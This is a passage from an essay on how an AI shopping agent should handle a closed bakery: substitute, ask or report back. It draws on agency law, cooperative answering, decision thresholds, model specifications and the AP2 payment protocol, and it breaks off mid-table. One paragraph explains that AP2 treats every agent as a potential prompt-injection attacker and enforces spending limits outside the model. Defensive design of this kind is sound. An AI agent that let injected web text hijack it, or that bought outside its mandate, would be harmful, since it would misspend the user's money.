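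An agent owes the principal information as well as obedience. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* lists a duty to inform the principal of all material facts that affect their interests. A change of bakery is surely one of those facts when the principal named a particular bakery, so the agent must disclose the substitution even if it had authority to make it. If the company behind the agent earns a commission from the replacement bakery, the *Restatement* is stricter, because it bars an agent from taking such a benefit from a third party unless the principal consents after learning all the facts that would reasonably affect their judgment.

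### The doctor who came instead

A Missouri case closely resembles the problem of the closed shop. In April 1881 Thad Sparkman's wife was ill, and he sent his brother John to fetch Dr McCowen. John couldn't get him, so he fetched his own next choice, Dr Bartlett, and told him that Thad wanted him. When Bartlett reached the house, Thad came out and said that they didn't need him now because the trouble was over. Bartlett left and later sued for his $10 fee. The trial judge told the jury that Bartlett couldn't recover anything.

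On appeal, in *Bartlett v. Sparkman* (1888), Chief Justice Norton held that the judge should have let the jury decide. The general rule was that an agent with limited authority can't bind the principal by going beyond it, unless the principal ratifies the act by approving it afterwards with full knowledge of the facts. But Norton thought that following an instruction to the letter can sometimes defeat its purpose, which here was to get a physician for a sick woman. Without McCowen, John could either ride about fourteen miles back for further instructions or find another physician. Norton regarded this as an emergency that could justify a substitute. He added that Thad had "virtually ratified" the choice by saying that the trouble was over, rather than that he had never authorised anyone to hire Bartlett.

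The case supports substitution, but the reasons for it hardly apply to an agent that can send a text message. With a patient waiting, John had to either travel fourteen miles or decide for himself. His choice also shows why a principal might want to be asked. He testified that the doctor acted as if he was drunk, and that they had a beer at the saloon and drank from the doctor's bottle on the way. Bartlett was a physician, so he met the purpose as Norton stated it, but Thad might well have preferred to wait for McCowen.

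Silent substitution also makes ratification difficult. If ratification requires full knowledge, a principal who serves a substitute cake believing that Rosa made it hasn't ratified the purchase. The agent must still report the substitution to have it ratified. By then the principal has fewer options than if the agent had reported before buying, because the money has been spent and the other cakes may have sold out.

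Other legal authorities set similar conditions for acting without permission. The California Civil Code's *Power to disobey instructions*, enacted in 1872, lets an agent disobey when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with them. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) has nearly the same wording. The article *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* describes the doctrine as fragmented but united by two practical conditions: there must be a necessity, and communication must be impracticable.

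The first *Restatement* also required something substantial to be at stake. If an unforeseen situation arose that the agent's instructions didn't cover, and the agent couldn't practicably contact the principal, the agent could do what they reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss to the principal. Stearns (1934) quoted this rule in *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria*, a Rhode Island case in which the principal was a benefit society whose president had sued its other officers. A court order barred those officers from calling a meeting, so the society couldn't authorise a lawyer. The court held that the officers could hire one for it.

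Courts don't extend the emergency rule to every urgent purchase. In *A. V. Wills & Sons v. Irby* (1923), a foreman had hired an undertaker after an accident killed a worker. The Arkansas court said that the rule applied in cases of extreme urgency when the principal was far away. It didn't cover the undertaker, so the employer owed nothing unless it had ratified the arrangement. A missing birthday cake seems a weaker emergency than a funeral. An agent that can't reach the principal before three could say that the substitute is clearly in their interest, but it would struggle to show a substantial loss.

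The law partly supports the view that the agent should report back. An agent that isn't sure what the principal meant by naming the shop has a good reason to ask before spending the money, if the principal can answer. But the law may let the agent go ahead without a reply if the principal's purpose is plain and the agent tells the principal.

### What a good report contains

An agent that reports only "The order could not be completed" leaves the principal to do most of the errand. Database researchers dealt with a similar problem decades ago, and *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) surveys their work. The field took Grice's maxims as its standard, so an answer had to be correct, useful and not misleading.

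The survey takes an example from the researcher Kaplan. A student asks a university database who passed a certain course last autumn and gets the answer "No one", which suggests that the course is very hard. The student asks who failed, and gets "No one" again. It becomes clear that the course never ran only when the student asks who taught it and gets the same answer. Kaplan called this *stonewalling*. All three answers are true, but a helpful person would have told the student straight away that there was no such course.

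To avoid this, a system can look for the smallest part of a request that fails. For example, a database that finds no employees with red cars should check whether any employees own cars. Another researcher, Janas, worked out how to do this without testing every combination of conditions. A request with four conditions has 14 such combinations.

The birthday errand also has four conditions: a lemon cake, about £30, from Rosa's, by three on Saturday. The smallest set of conditions that can't be met together is "from Rosa's" and "by three on Saturday". Rosa's can supply a cake on Sunday, and another shop can supply one on Saturday. If the agent reports this, the principal knows they can keep either the shop or the day. "There are no lemon cakes" would be false, and "Rosa's has no lemon cake today" would be misleading because it suggests that Rosa's is open and has other cakes.

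The reason for the failure can also matter. Some systems in the survey distinguish a request that happens to have no answer today from one that a fixed rule makes impossible, and warn the user that the impossible request will fail again. A principal with a weekly order would want to know whether Rosa's is closed for one Saturday or has stopped opening on Saturdays.

A system can also offer the nearest alternatives. In one of the survey's examples, a traveller asks for a flight from Paris to Washington between 17:00 and 21:00, and the system offers one at 21:05. When there is no suitable flight between two airports, another system looks for other ways to travel between the areas they serve. Gaasterland and colleagues call this *relaxation*, because the system loosens the conditions of the request. The system only presents what it has found, so the user still makes the decision.

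When a system relaxes a request, it has to decide which condition to loosen, and it can choose wrongly. A five-minute difference may not matter to one traveller but may make another miss the last train home. The researcher Motro proposed letting the user choose which condition to loosen. For the birthday errand, the agent could ask whether the principal would rather change the shop or the day. If it lists particular cakes, it should explain how each differs from the one the principal asked for and say what it couldn't establish, such as whether the bakery across the road uses nuts.

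The agent should also report the deadline. In another of the survey's examples, a passenger asks when the Windsor train leaves, and the answer is 4:00 pm, five minutes from now, at gate 7. The passenger didn't ask how long was left, but needs to know to catch the train. Likewise, a principal who reads that a bakery has a lemon cake may not reply until lunch unless the agent adds that the bakery will hold the cake only until noon.

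A good report on the birthday errand might therefore read: "Rosa's is closed today and reopens tomorrow, so I haven't ordered the cake. The bakery across the road has a lemon cake for £34 and will hold it until noon, but I couldn't find its ingredients. The supermarket has one for £12, with the ingredients listed on the packet. Rosa's could make yours for tomorrow. Did you want Rosa's for a particular reason?" The last question takes a few seconds to read and lets the principal mention the allergy or the friendship.

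Even if the principal has already allowed a substitute, the agent must describe it accurately. The survey gives the example of an engineer who asks an assistant over the radio whether they have loosened a hose, when the assistant has detached it. "Yes" would be true, but the engineer would think the hose was still attached. Similarly, an agent that has bought a cake from the shop across the road shouldn't answer "Did you get the cake?" with a plain "yes".

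Too much information can make a report less useful, and one that lists every cake in the city is hardly better than stonewalling. One system in the survey let users limit the length of explanations in advance. The agent has to guess the principal's goals to choose what to include, and Gaasterland and colleagues warn that a system that guesses wrongly can be less cooperative than one that never considered those goals. An agent that assumes the party matters most might list only the cakes available on Saturday. A principal who mainly wanted to help Rosa would not learn that she could bake one for Sunday.

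## The view that the agent should weigh a substitute against a question

This view falls between always substituting and always reporting back. In each case, the agent weighs the likely harm of a wrong substitute against the burden of a question. It might buy another brand of birthday candles and mention it afterwards, but text the principal before buying another bakery's cake.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

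The computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked out this comparison for office software in the Microsoft paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step. Horvitz complained that software agents guessed badly at what users wanted, gave too little weight to the costs and benefits of acting for them, and acted at poor moments. In a university lecture on the timing of such systems, Mutlu calls the paper the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted and quotes its central idea, that the best action under uncertainty depends on "balancing the expected costs and benefits".

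Horvitz tried the idea in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help schedule meetings. A patent that Horvitz filed in April 1999 describes a program that makes a similar choice. It reads a text and either acts on it automatically or suggests an action, which it carries out only if the user approves.

The program can't be sure whether the user has a particular goal, such as arranging a meeting. Knowt's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, study notes on the paper, lists four outcomes, since the program can act or hold back and the user may or may not have the goal. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1. The expected value of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely the user is to have the goal, and the expected value of holding back is calculated the same way. The two are equal at one probability, and the program should act only above it.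 Opening an unwanted calendar is a small nuisance, so the program can do it on fairly weak evidence, but it should be much surer before accepting an invitation on the user's behalf.

Asking the user is another option, with its own values. It helps little when the program is nearly certain either way, because the answer would seldom change what the program does. So the program usually has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, acts above the higher one, and asks in between.

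### The rule for a closed shop

In the birthday errand, the agent knows that the principal wants a cake but not whether they would accept the £34 one across the road. Let *p* be the probability that they would. Let *V* be the cake's value, minus its price, to a principal who would accept it, and *L* what a principal who would have refused it loses if the agent buys it anyway. Let *c* be the value lost by asking. Having no cake has a value of zero.

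Buying without asking is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Asking first is worth *pV* − *c*, because the principal approves the cake with probability *p* and spends time on the question either way.

Asking is therefore better whenever (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*, that is, when the expected loss from a wrong cake exceeds the burden of asking. The value of having a cake for the party cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether to ask, provided that the principal answers while the cake is still available. A principal who would accept the cake then gets it either way, and the question only helps one who would have refused it.

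Suppose a question costs £1. If the bakery gives refunds, a wrong cake might cost the principal £5 in time and trouble, and the agent should buy without asking only if *p* is above 0.80. Without refunds, the loss might be £40, for the price of the cake plus some annoyance, and *p* has to be above 0.975. An agent that is 90 per cent sure would buy the refundable cake, where the expected loss is 50p, but ask about the non-refundable one, where it is £4.

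The agent should also ask only if the user is likely enough to accept the substitute. If an accepted cake is worth £20, asking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.05. An agent that finds only a pork pie should report that Rosa's is closed without asking whether the pie would do.

The range in which the agent should ask shrinks as the cost of a question rises. If the cake is refundable, the agent should never ask once a question costs more than £4. If it is non-refundable, that limit is a little over £13. Answering a text message rarely costs the user that much, but it might if the user is a surgeon who has to step away from an operation.

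How much of a burden a question is depends on the person and the moment. According to Microsoft, several prototypes from this line of research used machine learning to infer a computer user's mental load and shifting focus of attention. In the birthday errand the burden is probably small, because the agent owes the principal a message about Rosa's anyway, and the question adds only the trouble of replying.

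### When the reply comes late or not at all

If the agent can't reach the principal, it must either buy the cake or buy nothing. Buying is better when *pV* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is above *L*/(*V* + *L*). This is the threshold for acting in the version of Horvitz's scheme without questions. The figures below assume that *V* is £20 and a question costs £1.

| | Refundable cake (*L* = £5) | Non-refundable cake (*L* = £40) |
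|---|---|---|
| Principal can answer | Buy without asking above 0.80 | Buy without asking above 0.975 |
| Agent can't reach the principal | Buy above 0.20 | Buy above 0.67 |

An agent that can't get an answer may therefore buy on much weaker evidence. Agency law makes a similar allowance, as in the case of the Missouri doctor. But this gives an agent more freedom when its message fails to arrive, so it should try seriously to reach the user before buying on weaker evidence. Sending one email that goes unread isn't a serious attempt if the agent could also have phoned.

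The principal can often answer, but not soon. Let *q* be the probability that the substitute is still available when the reply comes. Asking is then worth *qpV* − *c*. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure the principal would accept the non-refundable cake. Buying at once is worth £14. Asking is worth £17 if the cake is certain to be there later, but only £13.40 if there is a one in five chance that somebody else buys it first. The two options are worth the same when *q* is about 0.83.

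Once delay matters, the value of the cake no longer cancels out of the comparison between buying and asking. The more the principal would enjoy an acceptable cake, the more they lose if the agent asks and the bakery sells out. A three o'clock deadline is therefore a reason to buy sooner only to the extent that waiting makes the principal less likely to get a cake in time.

The agent can also ask and set itself a deadline. Suppose the bakery will hold the cake until noon and there is a 70 per cent chance that the principal replies by then. If the agent asks and gives up at noon, the plan is worth £11.60. If it asks and buys at noon when it has heard nothing, the plan is worth £15.80, which is also more than the £14 from buying at once. The agent doesn't have to treat silence as approval. At noon it is in the same position as an agent that can't reach its principal, and the 0.9 chance that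 the principal would accept the substitute is well above the 0.67 needed to justify buying it.

### What holds and refunds change

A hold raises *q*. If a free hold removes the one-in-five risk of losing the cake, the value of asking rises from £13.40 to £17. A £5 cancellation charge would lower that only to £16.50, since the agent expects to cancel one time in ten.

A refund lowers *L*, the loss from buying the wrong cake. If *L* falls from £40 to £5, the value of buying at once rises from £14 to £17.50, which is 50p more than the value of asking, even if nobody else will buy the cake in the meantime. With a good refund policy, an agent that is 90 per cent sure should buy without asking and tell the principal straight away.

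The calculation holds only if the agent tells the principal about the substitution. A principal who doesn't know that the cake came from another shop has no reason to cancel it, and may have eaten it by the time they find out. Silent substitution can therefore turn a £5 mistake back into a £40 one. The agent also needs to check the refund terms, because a bakery may refund an order only until it ices the cake.

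### Errors in the agent's own figures

The main weakness of this view is that it relies on the agent's own estimates. Suppose the agent gives the non-refundable cake a 98 per cent chance of approval when principals accept such cakes 90 per cent of the time. The agent buys the cake because 98 per cent is above the threshold, but the purchase is worth £14 on average, and a question would have been worth £17. The decision depends on the difference between 97 and 98 per cent, and an agent would have to be remarkably well calibrated to tell them apart on a matter like this.

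Defenders can answer that, if the cake will still be there, an unnecessary question wastes at most £1, while failing to ask can cost up to £39. An agent that tends to be overconfident should therefore require a safety margin before it buys. Its developer can also record how often principals accept its substitutes. If they have accepted only 90 per cent of those the agent rated 98 per cent likely to be accepted, the agent can use 90 per cent in the formula. But records of ordinary errands will contain few of the rare cases that do the most harm.

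As those cases show, *L* is hard to estimate because the loss depends on why the principal named Rosa's, which the agent doesn't know. In the earlier invented figures, the allergy accounts for only one in six refusals but five-sixths of the expected loss. An agent that estimates *L* from a typical refusal, in which the principal is mildly annoyed, will badly underestimate the average loss.

A much smaller chance can have the same effect. Suppose an agent is 98 per cent sure that a refundable cake will be accepted and assumes that every refusal costs £5. It calculates an expected loss of 10p and buys the cake. But suppose also that one such errand in a thousand involves an allergic guest, and that serving them the wrong cake does harm equivalent to £10,000. This adds £10 to the expected loss, ten times the cost of a question. On these figures even a one-in-ten-thousand chance would justify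 asking, and an agent that applied the calculation literally would ask about nearly everything people eat.

Honest reporting reduces the problem considerably. A parent who learns where the cake came from can keep it off the table, so the mistake wastes about £34 and harms nobody. If 99 per cent of principals read the message before the party, the allergy adds about 13p to the expected loss instead of £10, and buying the refundable cake is reasonable again. If one in ten principals misses the message, the allergy adds about £1.03, and the agent should ask. An agent that plans to buy and then tell the principal should therefore consider whether the principal will see the message in time, since someone driving until half past two may well miss it.

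None of this helps an agent that never considers allergies. Its developer can partly compensate by requiring it to ask about certain purchases, such as food for guests or medicine, however sure it is. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes the view attractive, but it adds only one short message, and the agent can remember the answer for next time.

Another objection is that predicting approval accurately isn't the same as getting it. Some principals dislike an agent spending their money without asking, even when they like what it bought. The formula can count this as a cost of buying first. If being left out is as bad for a principal as losing £2, and a question costs £1, asking is worthwhile even when the agent is certain they would say yes. Harms doubts that a corrigible agent should do such a calculation at all, and putting a price on permission would not address that doubt.

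### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of a regularly revised public document on how the company wants its models to behave, states the formula in words. Models should weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", and should first look for the answer in the context or in trusted sources. Trivial questions waste the user's time, but wrong assumptions can have irreversible effects, such as a payment. Unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the task is too unclear, the model should usually make an attempt and say what further information would help.

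The same edition has a stricter test for side effects, which include spending money. When the user's preference remains unclear, OpenAI wants the model to make assumptions that are acceptable across the plausible scenarios and to avoid significant risks that the user hasn't approved. The £34 cake fails this test because it is unacceptable in the allergy scenario, even if convenience is likely enough for the cake to do well on average. If the principal can't answer, the test may favour the supermarket's £12 cake, which is cheap and, if its label rules out nuts, safe. A free hold on the £34 cake also passes. OpenAI prefers steps that the model can easily undo itself to steps that the user would have to undo, so a hold that the agent can cancel is better than a cake that the principal has to take back.

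The 2025 edition also requires a *scope of autonomy*, a shared understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. If the model can't complete a task within the scope, it has to tell the user and ask for a wider one. It may not go outside the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the model lists its plan, including the hotel's location, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm it. If every hotel near Canary Wharf were full, the model would have to go back to the user.

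Someone who says "order a lemon cake for about £30 from Rosa's" hasn't agreed to a list like that. The agent must ask before buying elsewhere if Rosa's is part of the scope, but the bakery across the road may qualify if the scope is a lemon cake at around that price by three. OpenAI also lets the model announce and carry out actions that a request logically requires, but requires confirmation for actions that the request doesn't clearly imply. Buying from a rival bakery looks more like the second kind, so the 2025 text somewhat favours asking when the principal can reply. But OpenAI tells models to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and most people who name a bakery probably don't have an allergic guest in mind.

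The text is much clearer about silent substitution. By default, the model must not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and it should volunteer anything it has done that a reasonable user might find surprising, which surely includes using a different bakery. OpenAI allows either the user or the developer of an app to override this default with an explicit instruction.

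OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and that they must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. A closed shop is one such situation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness to intent is now the foundation of the framework and requires models to understand what people want instead of simply following their words.

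Some of the new examples support acting on the purpose behind an instruction. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model checks whether they want to make an exception. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it orders them without asking, because the rule wasn't meant to cover that. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports another example, in which a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them.

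Other examples support reporting back. In one that Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. As with the £34 cake, the remaining option costs money. But the cake would give many principals nearly everything they wanted, while paying the fee is exactly what this user wanted to avoid.

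According to the passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new edition also allows a model to help users reflect on what they want, but the model shouldn't treat its forecast of what they might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". The passage concerns people who might reconsider something, such as sending an angry email. Applied to shopping, it would mean that a 98 per cent chance that the user would accept a substitute isn't consent to buy it. It needn't rule out every purchase based on a good guess, since the cupcake example allows one, but in that example the user had at least asked for cupcakes.

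thezvi also quotes an example about an allergy. A user tells the model to find a nearby place and order chicken pad Thai if it costs less than $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should choose a restaurant, mention what it noticed, and ask whether to add a note before it places the order. It would be wrong to ignore the allergy, and also wrong to add the note without asking. So even an explicit instruction to go ahead doesn't remove the need for a question when the model has seen evidence of a serious risk. In the birthday errand there may be no such email, and an agent that follows the example faithfully could still buy the £34 cake. thezvi criticises the choice of dish, since pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, and complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult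 cases.

The new edition makes controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override, where previously it was a fixed rule. A principal can presumably now say "just get a cake, I don't care what it costs" and have the agent act on that. Infobae reports that the section also has clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. This guidance is unlikely to be a formula. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that March, OpenAI described its guidance on side effects as a set of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, and said there was no "single mechanical rule". It also acknowledged that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

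Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more openly on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* says rules are predictable and make violations easier to spot, but can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly in circumstances nobody foresaw. It also says helpfulness should reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions, not "naive instruction-following". An agent that found Rosa's closed and looked no further would fall short of that.

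Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. In its example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't serve them, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping them. A rule that agents must stop whenever a shop is closed could similarly teach them to ask questions mainly to avoid blame.

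But Anthropic accepts firm rules where mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes critical, or where a model's judgment may not be robust enough. That would support requiring the agent to ask about food for guests, while letting it decide about candles by itself. When nothing suggests an allergy, Anthropic's approach leaves the decision about Rosa's to the model's judgment, and OpenAI's depends on whether the shop's name is a limit on the errand or a detail of it. An agent could find support in either document for buying the refundable £34 cake and saying so at once, or for sending a text first.

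## The view that substitutes should be agreed in advance

The agent's guesses matter much less if the principal has already said which cakes will do. On this view, the principal should say this when they give the instruction, because they know why they chose Rosa's and are already talking to the agent. If Rosa's is closed, the agent follows the substitution instructions and has clear authority to buy the substitute. Without those instructions, a court would have to infer that authority from the principal's purpose.

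### What delivery services ask their customers

Shoppers for grocery delivery services find items missing every day, so the services ask customers at checkout what to do. Shipt's *What are substitution preferences?*, updated in March 2026, lists three options. Under "contact me", the default, the shopper asks about every missing item and suggests substitutes. Under "do not substitute", the shopper doesn't look for substitutes. Under "choose a backup", the customer picks a second item for the shopper to buy if the first is out of stock, and the shopper gets in touch only as needed.

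Another Shipt help page lists "choose for me", which leaves the substitute to the shopper's judgement, in place of the chosen backup. The page is undated but probably older. If so, Shipt has replaced an option that relied on the shopper guessing well with one that lets the customer decide.

Customers have reason to want substitutes agreed in advance. Hoang and Breugelmans, who study online grocery shopping, report that 30 to 45 per cent of shoppers say they are dissatisfied with substitutions. Some grocers let customers plan further ahead, and RetailWire's *Can AI solve e-grocery's erratic out-of-stock substitutions?* mentions one that accepts a second and a third choice.

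These options apply when the shop is open but the item is missing. A backup cake from Rosa's is no use when Rosa's is closed, so the birthday errand needs fallbacks at other shops.

### An instruction for the birthday cake

A principal with an allergic guest might write:

> Please order a lemon cake from Rosa's for Saturday's party, ready to collect by 3 pm. If Rosa's can't supply one in time, buy one from the bakery across the road, but only if the bakery confirms that it keeps nuts out of its kitchen. If that fails, buy the supermarket's, but only if the label rules out nuts. If none of the three has a suitable lemon cake, try them in the same order for another flavour. Don't spend more than £36, change the day, or buy anything that may contain nuts. If you haven't found a cake by noon, buy nothing and text me what you tried and what is left. If I don't reply by one, ring Sam and let him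 decide. Whatever you buy, tell me straight away which shop it came from.

When the agent finds Rosa's closed, it rings the bakery across the road. If that bakery uses ground almonds, the agent checks the label on the £12 supermarket cake, buys it, and tells the principal.

The agent doesn't need to know which guest has the allergy, or even that anyone does. A principal who wants to support Rosa can likewise write "Rosa's or not at all, and Sunday is fine" without mentioning the friendship. A principal who named Rosa's for convenience can write "any lemon cake under £40".

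### Turning the instruction into limits that others can check

An agent can misread or ignore an instruction. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google created for purchases by AI agents, lets shops and payment companies enforce some of the instruction's terms. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reported in April that Google was giving the standard to an industry group and adding support for purchases made while the user is away.

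For such a purchase, the agent first repeats back what it thinks the user wants. It then drafts a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what it may do. The user sees the mandate on a screen that no language model controls and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The mandate is "open" at this stage because it sets limits without naming a final order. The agent later assembles an order and signs a "closed" mandate for it. The shop checks the order against the user's limits, and the payment companies check the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires them to use conventional code for these checks, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

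AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page takes control of an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. Its checks also restrain an honest but overconfident agent. An agent that is 98 per cent sure the principal would like a cake from the bakery across the road still can't buy it if that bakery isn't on the list.

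The limits in version 0.2 cover only part of the birthday instruction. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines the limits on the order, and the *Payment Mandate* defines the limits on the money.

| Part of the instruction | Limit in AP2 version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Only these three shops | A list of allowed merchants |
| Only these cakes, and only one of them | A list of acceptable items and a quantity |
| Rosa's first | None, because neither list has an order of preference |
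| No more than £36 | A maximum payment |
| No nuts | None |
| Ready by 3 pm | None on collection or delivery, though the mandate can expire at a set time |
| Tell me which shop it came from | None |

A mandate that lists all three shops would therefore let the agent buy the £34 cake even while Rosa's is open. The agent has to apply the ranking itself, and no shop checks that it does. Similarly, a mandate that expires at noon stops the agent from ordering at one o'clock, but it still lets the agent order at eleven from a shop that won't have the cake ready until five.

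In an earlier version of AP2, the "intent mandate" held a description in ordinary language, such as "cool red shoes in my size", along with optional lists of merchants and products, an expiry time, and yes-or-no fields for whether the purchase had to be refundable and whether the user had to confirm the basket. A description can include "no nuts", but conventional code can't reliably check an order against it. Version 0.2 has no field for requiring refundability, although a shop's signed order can state its returns policy.

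Developers can add new types of limit, including one for nuts, but they have to define what information it contains and how to test an order against it. A shop that doesn't recognise the new limit must treat it as failed. Rosa's rival would then have to refuse the order even if its kitchen were free of nuts, which is frustrating but much better than ignoring the limit.

The protocol also protects some of the principal's privacy. The agent shows each shop only the parts of the mandate that the shop needs to check, so the bakery across the road doesn't have to learn that it was second choice. The spending limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, so unless the bakery handles its own payments, it doesn't have to see that the principal would pay £36 for a £34 cake.

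### When no permitted option is left

If the agent tries to order from a shop that isn't on the list, the shop rejects the mandate. AP2 treats this as a final error, so the agent can't use that mandate for that purchase. If the shop can't tell whether the order meets a limit, it can return a different error, and the agent can ask the user to approve the order directly. A shop can also insist on confirmation if it is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs.

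None of this happens if all three shops are closed. The agent has no order to submit, so no shop returns an error, and the mandate eventually expires. The principal finds out only if the agent tells them. AP2's documentation calls notifications important for keeping users in control, but the agent has to report at noon and then ring Sam because the principal told it to.

Google has been more cautious in its own shopping tools than the protocol requires. Srinivasan (2025), in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, describes an "agentic checkout" for items whose price a user is tracking. The user specifies the item, including its size and colour, and how much they want to spend. When the price falls within that budget, Google notifies them and, if the shop is eligible, offers to buy the item. Google completes the purchase only after the user confirms the purchase and shipping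 details.

This resembles an instruction with firm limits and no fallbacks. If the user is tracking a medium red coat and only the blue one gets cheaper, they haven't authorised Google to buy it. The final confirmation also lets them notice something they forgot to specify. But a user who is driving when the offer arrives may miss it, which advance permission is meant to prevent.

Google's newer Universal Cart, launched in the United States on 15 October 2026, holds items from several shops and alerts the user when one comes back into stock. Here too, the shopper completes the checkout, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*, which adds that Google classes the cart with tools that give shoppers control, separately from features that act for them.

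### The burden of deciding in advance

The birthday instruction is very long for a £30 cake, yet it doesn't cover what the agent should do if Rosa's can supply only half a cake, or if the supermarket's last cake has somebody else's name on it. Nobody can list every contingency, and most of the effort goes into planning for problems that never arise.

Baymard Institute, which tests how people use shopping websites, found that 76 per cent of users had at least some difficulty with grocery substitutions. Some spent more than ten minutes choosing an option for each item. One objected to making "17 hypothetical grocery decisions" without knowing whether anything was out of stock. Another went through her whole basket on Amazon's Whole Foods site before a box appeared that would have turned off all substitutions at once.

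In the earlier example of ten items that are each 90 per cent likely to be in stock, a customer who chooses a backup for each will use only one of them on average. But if each backup is also 90 per cent likely to be in stock, independently of everything else, the shopper has to ask the customer a question on about one trip in ten instead of two in three. The benefit is smaller when items tend to be unavailable together, as they are when a whole shop is closed.

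Choosing substitutes in advance is tedious partly because shopping websites make people open a menu for every item. With an agent, a person can just say "no nuts, otherwise whatever is closest." The agent can also draft the fallbacks for the person to correct, though a busy person may approve the draft without reading it properly.

Baymard Institute recommends asking for a single substitution preference for the whole basket, or asking only about items at risk of running out. An agent can take the second approach by checking Rosa's opening hours as soon as it receives the errand. If the principal gives the instruction on Thursday, the agent can mention the Saturday closure while the principal is still in the conversation. Many of Baymard's users also liked the idea of a shop contacting them once an item was unavailable. Baymard hadn't tested that option, but the users' preference supports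 reporting back over planning ahead.

### A permitted cake with nuts in it

An order can also meet the agreed limits and still miss the principal's purpose. If the principal lists the £34 cake as a fallback but forgets to mention nuts, the order passes every check in AP2 because the shop, item and price are all permitted. The same could happen if the principal checked the ingredients last year and the bakery has since changed the recipe.

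Signing could even leave the principal worse off, because the shop can use the signed mandate as evidence in a dispute. A principal who complains about the cake may then have to explain why they approved it. An agent might also treat the approval as a reason to stop looking for problems.

Defenders of the view can reply that a list of permitted substitutes doesn't oblige the agent to buy any of them. If the agent sees almonds in a cake's ingredients, it should still ask before buying the cake for a children's party. This is a good reply, but it means the agent needs some judgement even when the principal has planned ahead.

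Firm limits can also block a substitute the principal would accept. If the only safe cake costs £36.50, an agent with a £36 ceiling must check with the principal, who would almost certainly pay the extra 50p. This takes one text message if the principal can answer, but if neither they nor Sam can, the party has no cake.

### A standing default and a few firm limits

The best answer to both objections is a short instruction that applies to every errand, such as "For household basics under £5, buy the closest match and tell me. For anything else, ask. Never buy food that may contain nuts."

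Research on shoppers gives some support for treating household basics differently from other purchases. RetailWire's *BOPIS substitution processes need work* (2022) reports on an Auburn University-led study of orders placed online and collected in a shop. Customers were more likely to be satisfied with substitutes for staples, such as ketchup and paper towels, than for things they buy for pleasure, such as coffee and perfume. The researchers concluded that the categories bought most for pleasure are ill-suited to substitution offers. That seems too strong for a birthday cake, since many hosts would rather have their second choice than nothing, but it does support asking them.

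Someone still has to choose a default for customers who never state a preference. Shipt contacts the customer by default, while Baymard found that Instacart, Kroger and Amazon's Whole Foods site replaced missing items with the best match unless the customer changed the setting. A company that builds a shopping agent would likewise have to decide whether the agent should substitute or report back when the customer hasn't said.

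A default with a few limits probably covers most grocery shopping. Baymard found that many users want to substitute either everything or nothing, so one setting is enough for them. A default is less reliable for a party, because a rule the principal wrote in March won't cover the allergy of a guest they invited in October. The agent can reduce that risk by asking "Does it have to be Rosa's?" when it accepts the errand.

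## Can an agent tell which substitute the person would accept?

Most people will never write down which cakes they would accept, so an agent must estimate this before it substitutes or decides whether to ask. It can use what it knows about the person it is acting for and about what other people do when something is missing.

### Working back from what the principal did

Suppose the agent starts with a 60% probability that the person named Rosa's for convenience, 25% that they named it because a guest has an allergy, and 15% that they named it because Rosa is a friend. The person would accept the £34 cake from across the road only if they named Rosa's for convenience, so the probability that they would accept it is 60%.

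The agent then learns that the principal walks past a nearer bakery, which also sells a lemon cake, to get to Rosa's. Someone who only wanted convenience would seldom do that, so suppose the chance is 0.2 if the reason is convenience and 0.8 if it is either an allergy or friendship. Bayes' rule multiplies each reason's starting probability by the chance of the walk given that reason, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to one.

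| Why the principal named Rosa's | Before | Chance of passing the nearer bakery | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
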